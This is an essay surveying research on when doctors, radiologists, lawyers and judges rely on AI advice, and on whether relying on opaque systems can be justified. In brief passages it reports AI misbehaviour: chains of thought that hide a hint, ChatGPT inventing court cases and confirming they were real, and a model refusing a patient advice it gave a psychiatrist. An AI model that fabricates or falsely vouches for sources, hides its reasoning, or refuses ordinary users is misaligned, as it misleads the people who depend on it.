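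A doctor can meet this standard if she knows a fact that the AI did not have. For example, a patient may have told her that he stopped taking his tablets a month ago, while his record says he still takes them. The best of the bail judges seem to have used information in this way. If she can give the AI the missing fact, she should do so before overriding it, since its diagnosis may change. Feeling sure is not enough, unless she knows from past results that she is usually right when she feels sure.

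All of this depends on whether the scores apply to her own patients, which is doubtful for several reasons. The doctors in the study were generalists, and 박 cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult in a real hospital. The journal also selects its cases because they are hard and instructive. A system that does well on them might still suggest rare diseases for patients with ordinary complaints, and nobody could tell this from its score on the hard cases.

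The simulation also supplies findings that someone in a hospital has to gather. A doctor must notice that a patient is short of breath, feel a swollen spleen or get a clear history from someone who is frightened or confused. If she misses the swelling, the AI never receives that finding. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study also did not establish what happened to patients. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

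The newer comparison is fairer to doctors. In an earlier version of the study, the AI scored 85% and the doctors 20%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that the doctors were not allowed to consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In the newer result, doctors with references scored 36%, which suggests that the restriction explained some of the gap, but not most of it.

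Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study of emergency diagnoses in which the gap was smaller. An OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. That study used a different model, different doctors and a looser definition of a right answer, so comparing the two gaps doesn't reveal how much of Microsoft's result comes from the simulation.

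### Who judges first

An organisation can change how much its staff rely on an AI system by changing when they see its output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 x-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could change their answers.

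When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged before seeing them. The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept their first answer in about 95% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. Yet the AI judged 94% of all findings correctly, compared with 90% or 91% for the radiologists.

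Seeing the AI's results first helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. The researchers compared accuracy on the findings about which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the correct answers were most reliable:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's results from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Seeing the results first raised accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. On these figures, seeing the results first produces more correct answers overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. This threshold is very rough because the differences are small and come from only 19 people. It also counts all mistakes equally, and an organisation may care more about catching the AI's errors than about the total number of correct answers.

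The order made little difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. Radiologists in the two groups marked 67% and 65% of the AI's critical flags as present, but 76% and 65% of its other flags. They may have looked harder when an animal's life was at stake. Judging first did not take longer, as both groups spent just over three minutes on each image.

The order can also affect a chatbot's opinion. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors in one group pasted their own answers into the chat together with the case, and the researchers had instructed the AI to ignore those answers when forming its opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial suggestions 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% in the group where the AI went first. The doctors' answers had apparently influenced the AI anyway, so its agreement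 was worth less as a second opinion. A doctor can avoid this by writing down her own diagnosis and giving the chatbot only the facts of the case.

### Experience, mistakes, time and incentives

More experienced radiologists accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, though even the most experienced accepted many. But in a later analysis of Agarwal and colleagues' data, radiologists' characteristics and skill did not predict who would benefit from AI, and years of experience made no significant difference in Everett and colleagues' trial. Experience may help professionals recognise a bad suggestion but not decide how much weight to give a good one.

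*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. National security professionals gave such advice less weight than the public did, and were less accurate as a result. Both studies used simple forecasting aids, and neither shows how a doctor reacts after months of seeing a tool succeed and fail.

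Time pressure can lead people to rely on AI too much or too little. The hurried breast radiologists in the American hospital mostly dismissed the software's marks. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy, but people kept relying on the chatbot. This may be because people in a hurry keep whichever answer they already have. The radiologists had formed their own opinions before they saw the marks, while many of the puzzle solvers had only the chatbot's answer.

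Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this did not significantly change how the AI affected them. In the puzzle experiments, a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer, together with immediate feedback, raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The feedback, which radiologists seldom get so quickly, may have mattered more than the money because it showed people when they had followed wrong advice from the chatbot.

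Professionals also have to consider who will be blamed if a decision turns out badly. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges in Kentucky who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions of risk did not, so the judges were not simply learning more about the defendants. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge with this motive may follow a recommendation whether or not she thinks it is accurate.

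## Do explanations help professionals judge when to rely on AI?

An explanation helps a professional judge an AI system's answer if it lets her check the answer with less work than it would take to find it herself. Most explanations that researchers have tested don't do this. They tend to make people more willing to accept the answer, sometimes even when it is wrong.

The hope behind explanations rests on five steps:

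1. The explanation shows the basis of the system's output.
2. The professional reads it.
3. If the basis is bad, she notices.
4. A bad basis means that the output is wrong.
5. She overrides the output and makes a better decision.

In the false alert example, the heat map marks a skin fold in red, and the radiologist recognizes the fold and dismisses the alert before a surgeon puts in a drain. But this requires all five steps to succeed. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

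An explanation doesn't help a professional judge when to rely on a system if it is unfaithful, like the chains of thought that never mentioned the professor's hint. Even a faithful explanation can fail to help, because good reasons don't always lead to right answers, or bad reasons to wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that a system can be wrong for a plausible reason, which gives the professional nothing to object to. It can also be right for a bad reason, so she may reject a correct answer. Even when she rightly rejects an answer, she still has to solve the case herself.

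### Clinicians who could see the fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice the warning when a heat map explaining an AI model's prediction points to something irrelevant. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest x-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was. In six cases they also saw an AI model's predictions, and in three of those six the model was systematically biased. About half of the clinicians saw image explanations with the predictions.

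Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

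With the biased model, clinicians did 2.3 points better when they saw explanations (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could have been due to chance. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI. The clinicians were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to see that a highlighted area had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

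Specialists did not clearly gain from heat maps either. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

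### Explanations that persuade

Both experiments used image models, whose explanations can only highlight parts of an image. Written reasons might help more, but they add the risk that fluent wording will convince professionals even when the reasoning is wrong.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations with people using an earlier generation of language software. Members of the public judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer reached 88%.

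People shown explanations were not significantly more accurate than people shown only a confidence score in any of the three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and law questions), even when a person had written the explanations. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and law questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there.

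More recent experiments with chatbots show a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
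|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Compared with an answer alone, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. On these figures, explanations lead to more correct decisions as long as the chatbot is right more than about 30% of the time, and this can happen even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found this problem in earlier studies, in which explanations seemed to help people but the AI alone would have done better.

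Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested chains of thought. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of which were wrong. Few of the graduates could solve the problems themselves.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
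|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of it | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The researchers conclude that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their data, though, people who read the chain of thought accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

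Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the actual chain of thought 57% of the time, even though a different model wrote that argument after the AI had answered. A professional's sense of understanding an AI system is therefore poor evidence of actual understanding.

### Answers that are cheap to check

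Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer, whether or not they show how the AI reached it. In their example, software reports that a maze has a way out. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the software also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance, using mazes of different sizes and an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw the route as a coloured line and others as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which takes much longer to check. The researchers reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they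 made checking easier.

A citation that a lawyer can open works like the coloured line. Suppose she has ten legal questions that would each take two hours to research. A chatbot answers them all and gets one wrong, and opening the cases it cites takes five minutes per question. If that always exposes a mistake, she spends 50 minutes checking and two hours researching the question the chatbot got wrong, instead of 20 hours researching all ten.

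A heat map doesn't give the radiologist such a shortcut. To interpret a red patch near the ribs, she has to decide whether the line beneath it is a skin fold or the edge of a lung, which is the question she started with. The patch may still help her find where to look, as the software's circles did for the chest radiologists at the American hospital.

Fok and Weld listed 29 experimental results to support their argument. In the 24 where the explanation did not let people verify the answer, people and AI together never clearly did better than either alone. In the five where people could use the explanation to verify the answer, the combination always did better. The pattern is striking, but five cases are few, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known.

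Even a good check of an AI's answer may cover only part of the question. A route through a maze shows that there is a way out, but not that the route is the shortest. Similarly, a later court may have overruled a case that supports a lawyer's argument, and a trial that supports one drug doesn't rule out a better one. No explanation can let a judge verify a prediction about whether a defendant will miss court, because the event hasn't happened yet.

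### Whether people do the checking

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a chatbot's answers reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and a lawyer can't assume that a chatbot's citations will be.

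People check the evidence behind an AI's verdict more when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 members of the public to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two documents behind each verdict with a click in the same window. Almost two thirds opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

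Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Written explanations made no significant difference to these rates, whether they defended the verdict or described why the AI was uncertain. However, participants given a written explanation were less likely to open all the evidence (55–57%, compared with 83% of those without one). Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance. It was also easy to be cautious, since choosing "more research" had no downside for participants.

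An explanation sometimes contains a contradiction that helps people notice the answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one chatbot answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself like this, so most people still missed or ignored the contradictions.

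The layout of written reasoning affects how easily people find mistakes in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats, then asked 50 people recruited through university classes to find them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 96% of the errors and raised false alarms on 8% of the correct examples. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, they located 57% and raised false alarms on 19%.

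The planned format won the preference vote by only 13 to 11. That small margin is one reason for suppliers not to rely on preferences, but a stronger one is that two almost equally popular formats differed greatly in use. The planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, which readers can see on the page, unlike a factor that the model left out.

### Making people think first

Designers can also try to stop people from accepting an answer before thinking about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

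When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the other three designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the other three designs and 49% for people with no AI, so those designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs made no significant difference, presumably because people who rejected more bad advice also rejected some good advice.

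Participants rated these designs as more complex than the ordinary one. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose software by staff satisfaction might end up with the version with which staff catch the fewest mistakes. A design that adds a 30-second wait for each patient would also take 50 minutes a day from a breast radiologist who assesses 100 patients.

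Another approach is to give people arguments both for and against an answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, though the difference could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who read a language model's arguments for both possible answers moved about a third less towards the model's own guess. This makes people more independent, but it improves their decisions only if they resist wrong guesses more than right ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) notes a similar limit in earlier research. Marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced over-reliance, but often took more time and did not reliably help people rely on AI appropriately.

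### Preferring not to know

All of these designs assume that people want to know whether the AI is wrong. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested that assumption in a working paper, which the school's AI Institute summarises in *Explanations on Mute*. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) gives the number of participants as 2,512.

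About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Those who earned more if the loan was repaid were especially likely to view the scores and to avoid the explanations. The gap was widest when they knew an explanation might involve race or gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness checks, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment.

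When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap almost disappeared. This suggests that saving effort was not participants' only reason for avoiding explanations. An explanation might have shown them that they were profiting from discrimination, and without one they could feel less guilty about following the score. But the participants were online volunteers. A real loan officer also has to think about auditors and colleagues, who could make her more or less willing to look at an explanation.

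People also undervalue explanations when no moral question arises. In a second experiment, an AI labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate, and asked again.

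The explanation was now worth more, because participants knew something about the gap that the AI didn't and could discount the label if the gap was the reason for it. Yet they would pay 26% less for the explanation. They would pay more, by 24%, only when Chan led them through the reasoning. A professional who skips the explanation may therefore never learn that information only she has is relevant.

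### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that institutions should avoid the problem by using models simple enough for people to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation can't agree with an opaque model in every case. If it did, it could replace the model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

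One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and whose formula is secret. An official who applies the rules can see at once if a wrong age or a missing conviction has changed the result.

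Rudin's claim that simple models need not be less accurate applies best to tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and previous offences. Critics usually reply that images and text are different. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels can't recognise a collapsed lung, and no readable model can answer a legal question as a chatbot can.

Some researchers have built partly readable networks for images. Barnett and colleagues (2021), a group that includes Rudin, designed one for mammograms that compares the edge of a lump with training examples. It classified the edges as accurately as an opaque network trained on the same data. This result covers one narrow task, so a hospital would need to run the same comparison for each tool. Even a small loss of accuracy matters. If 150 of every 1,000 scans showed a clot, a readable detector that found 90% of clots would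 miss four or five more per 1,000 scans than an opaque one that found 93%.

There is less evidence that readable models help people decide when to override them. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people made no significantly better decisions with readable models than with opaque models that had separate explanations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates of apartment prices but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Most of the bail judges also did worse than their points system, even though it was readable.

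Readable models have a clearer advantage before anyone uses them on a patient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Doctors could see the mistake in the model and remove it. An opaque network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

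## Can it be justified to rely on a system that nobody fully understands?

Philosophers disagree about whether a professional can justify relying on a system that nobody fully understands. Some think a good enough track record justifies it. Others think professionals owe people reasons for decisions that change their lives, however good the system's record is. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether AI in medicine has to be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

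Suppose a surgeon plans to operate on a 74-year-old man with an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of his abdomen. It will probably kill him if it bursts, but the operation is dangerous too. The hospital's AI model, which has a better record than the surgeon, recommends against surgery and gives no reason she can check.

A professional may have good grounds to believe an AI system's recommendation and still not be justified in acting on it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of justification. A bank, for example, could have excellent grounds to believe that an applicant will default and still wrong him by refusing to explain why it rejected him.

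### A proven record

The best-known case for relying on opaque systems comes from the philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), who compares them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, although researchers can't explain why it works. The argument runs roughly like this:

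1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody understands if careful tests show that it works.
2. Careful tests can also show that an AI system is accurate, even if nobody understands how it reaches its outputs.
3. Nothing about AI calls for a stricter standard than the one doctors apply to treatments.
4. Doctors may therefore use an opaque AI system if careful tests show that it is accurate.

London argues that neither a system nor the expert who uses it must be able to justify each recommendation from knowledge of causes. Medicine often lacks that knowledge, so requiring it would rule out much of what doctors already do well. The requirement could also hurt patients if a hospital chose a less accurate model because it was easier to explain, and that model missed diseases. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes London's argument as one of consistency, since doctors would judge AI by the same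 standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

According to Buijsman, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. For instance, people can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. In the same way, a doctor can be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right if a reliable system calculated it.

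Durán and Jongsma require evidence of a system's reliability beyond a high test score, including how developers specified, coded and maintained it and what experts know about the subject. A system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail this requirement even if it did well in tests, because experts have good reason to think that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

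### Where the comparison with drugs weakens

Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors can often expect a drug to work outside the trial that tested it, whereas a model's accuracy can drop sharply even at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

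A defender of London can reply that the hospital should test the model on its own patients, which doesn't require understanding how the model works. This is a good reply, but it narrows the conclusion, because a model's record then justifies relying on it only in the conditions where the record was collected. Opacity also makes those conditions harder to specify. Drug companies can list the patients they tested a drug on and have some idea which differences between patients matter. Nobody who tested the eye model knew in advance that the lighting in the room would matter.

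Another critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review objects to the example of lithium. A doctor who prescribes it doesn't know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. He has the condition that the trials studied, and he resembles the people who took part. If he belonged to an age group that the trials had hardly included, she could decide not to prescribe it. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, she doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

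The hospital's records can make up for some of this. Suppose the surgeon and the model have disagreed about 100 patients, and the model was right about 70 of them. Twenty of the 100 had kidney disease.

| | Disagreements | Model right | Surgeon right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney disease | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Other patients | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| All patients | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The overall record favours the model, but if the man with the aneurysm has kidney disease, the record for patients like him favours the surgeon. She could look at a narrower group, such as patients over 70 with kidney disease, but there might be only three of them. As the group narrows, the hospital eventually has too few cases to tell whether this patient is one of the exceptions.

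Reliabilists can answer that the surgeon also does well on average and has weak spots that nobody has found. So the problem doesn't give her a reason to prefer her own opinion, although it does make "the model is usually right" weaker evidence about one patient than it sounds.

Buijsman raises the separate difficulty that a more accurate system does not always lead to more accurate decisions. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Those whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. London's argument rests on results for patients, so he could accept the point and test the surgeon and the model together. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results once its effect on users is counted, its results give no reason to reject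 it.

### Are people any easier to understand?

Nobody can inspect a surgeon's reasoning either. She may believe she based her decision on the scan, when the patient's cheerful manner made him seem fitter than he is. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes this argument about scientists who classify data. Irrelevant features can influence them without their knowledge, and no one can rule this out, yet other scientists can still have rational grounds to trust them. If people can reasonably trust an opaque human mind, a general demand to see inside an AI system looks like a double standard.

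Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued that many proposed rules would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people, and that this standard is higher than necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) replied that the standards may well differ, but that AI should meet the higher one. Ross (2022) reports both views in *AI and the expert* and suggests comparing AI with experts instead of with ordinary people. A family that leaves home because meteorologists forecast a hurricane can't follow the forecasters' reasoning. A patient would need something like a medical education to follow all of his doctor's reasoning. Both the family and the patient act responsibly when they defer to the experts, even though their lives may be at stake.

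But the family relies on more than the forecasters' accuracy. Colleagues can question an expert, employers can retrain her, and a regulator can stop her from practising. She has also learned what her profession counts as a good reason, and she knows she may have to give one. Her explanation might not describe what went on in her head, but others can still hold her to it. If she says she is operating because the aneurysm has grown by a centimetre in six months, a colleague can check this on the scans and ask why she didn't operate on another patient whose aneurysm grew just as fast.

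People also know roughly what kinds of mistakes other people make. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. A passenger watching a human driver for signs of tiredness or distraction would never think to check whether the driver had mistaken the moon for a traffic light.

Ross replies that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so they could do without it if they had other good signs. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol. Researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but the public trusts it because of clinical trials, regulators and doctors. The paper also describes a transparent system that nobody would trust, which allocates donor organs by sensible rules but marks down anyone who drives a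 red sports car.

Institutions can build some of the same safeguards around AI that they have around doctors. A hospital can test a model, restrict its use, withdraw it and question the people who built it. These safeguards are much newer for AI, which justifies asking for more evidence about a model than about a surgeon. But that reason would weaken as the safeguards improved, so it doesn't support a permanent ban on systems that nobody can explain.

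The comparison with experts is also less useful to the surgeon than to her patient. He is a layperson who has to defer to an expert, and he expects her, among other things, to make a judgement of her own. Surgeons accept other specialists' conclusions every day, such as a radiologist's measurement of an aneurysm, but they can telephone the radiologist and ask about it.

### Decisions that require reasons

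Some philosophers think that accuracy cannot settle the matter, because people have a claim to reasons as well as to good results. Buijsman brings together several versions of this argument. Vredenburgh bases it on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to speak up for one's own interests, and Vaassen on people's ability to shape their lives. For Lazar, those who hold power over others must be able to explain how they use it. The core of the argument has four steps:

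1. People are entitled to some control over decisions that greatly affect their lives.
2. To exercise it, they need to know the reasons for a decision, so that they can plan around it or object to it.
3. An opaque system can't provide those reasons.
4. Professionals should therefore not let such a system settle decisions of this kind, even if it is accurate.

If a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that his debts are too high, he can pay some off and apply again, or point out that the bank has confused him with his brother. He can do neither if he knows only that the bank's software is 90% accurate.

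Requiring explanations could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose that following an opaque model would prevent ten more deaths in every 1,000 operations than following surgeons who can explain their decisions. A hospital that refused to use the model would be letting ten more patients in every 1,000 die so that the others could have explanations. Many patients would probably give up an explanation for a better chance of survival, and anyone who values patients' autonomy should take that preference seriously.

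Buijsman's answer is to explain the decision instead of the system. Professionals should avoid AI whose output has the same content as the final decision, such as "operate" or "do not operate", because the person who checks it can then only agree or disagree. They can use opaque AI in other roles, and Buijsman describes three:

- One system helps doctors who suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the doctors decide from the test results.
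- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. If either the AI or the remaining radiologist saw possible cancer, the woman had further tests.
- A health insurer lets software pay claims that score above a threshold. An employee who doesn't see any AI advice assesses all the others, so a person can explain every rejection.

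These arrangements keep much of the benefit of AI, but they don't remove its influence. If the sepsis system never suggests a certain test, the doctors may never consider the disease that test would have found, and their explanation of the diagnosis will cover only what they considered. The insurer's arrangement also depends on its software only approving claims, which gives customers nothing to challenge. Many decisions, such as a surgeon's choice between operating and waiting, have no such harmless option to automate.

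### A justification instead of an explanation

Babic and colleagues agree that people can demand reasons, but think they usually demand the wrong kind. A motivating reason is what actually led someone to act, while a normative reason is a consideration that makes the action right. In their example, a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease donates blood to get it tested. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

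Courts already review decisions this way. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion are sound, and normally ignores suspicions about what actually motivated the decision. On this view, a patient far down the queue for a kidney needs someone to show that his position is right, given his need, his chances of a successful transplant and the needs of others, and that his race played no part. He doesn't need to know how the software calculated his position. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

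*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that explaining a decision by giving reasons assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns, and that opaque models don't meet this condition. Someone who treats feature scores as the model's reasons may therefore expect too much of those scores and rely too heavily on the system.

The comparison with courts has a weakness, though. A trial judge writes the opinion that the appeal court reviews, but when a model makes a recommendation, a member of staff has to supply the reasons afterwards. If she can find respectable reasons for whatever the model recommends, her justification doesn't test the recommendation. The German loan officers who made up reasons for rejections they didn't understand did something close to this.

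A justification can fail, however, when someone examines many decisions together. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue in which 50 older white patients in poor health all rank above 50 younger black patients in good health, and they doubt that anyone could defend it. No single patient's position would have revealed the problem. Their approach therefore works better for checking a system's overall results than for answering one patient, unless the person justifying that patient's position can also reach a different conclusion from the model's.

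### Reasons that a doctor can learn from

Doctors can learn from a model's reasons. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment and consults a transparent model that recommends another. She sees that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into it and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind, and she will also know about the risk when she sees her next patient. If the model had been opaque, she could have helped this patient by deferring to it, but she would have learned nothing. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu also cite Kempt and Nagel, who argue that when a doctor disagrees with a system that can't explain itself, someone can choose between the two opinions but can't resolve the disagreement.

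The evidence so far gives little support to this hope. Most of the explanations that researchers have tested made people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu could reply that most of those explanations were poor. They count a system as transparent only if its explanation closely matches how it works, which excludes many heat maps and feature scores. But they accept that no such explanation may be possible for the most capable models. They conclude only that transparency is one reason to prefer a model, and that a hospital has to weigh it against accuracy.

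Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set a stricter test for chatbots and similar systems. They ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. Even if the system is accurate in general, they think it must also meet three conditions:

- It tells users when an answer is uncertain or outside what it does reliably, and keeps doing so if they press it.
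- It lets users check what an answer is based on and challenge it, in the time they actually have.
- It takes people's knowledge and questions seriously whoever they are.

A system's strong performance on one condition doesn't make up for failing another. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed court papers citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. One of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got a reply confirming that they were. Links to sources would have helped, but a lawyer who believes a confident answer has little reason to open them.

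Links alone are not enough either. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study in which three legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, and some of those answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. For the third condition, they use the example of a medical advice test in which a psychiatrist who asked how to reduce a drug dose safely received detailed guidance, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional.

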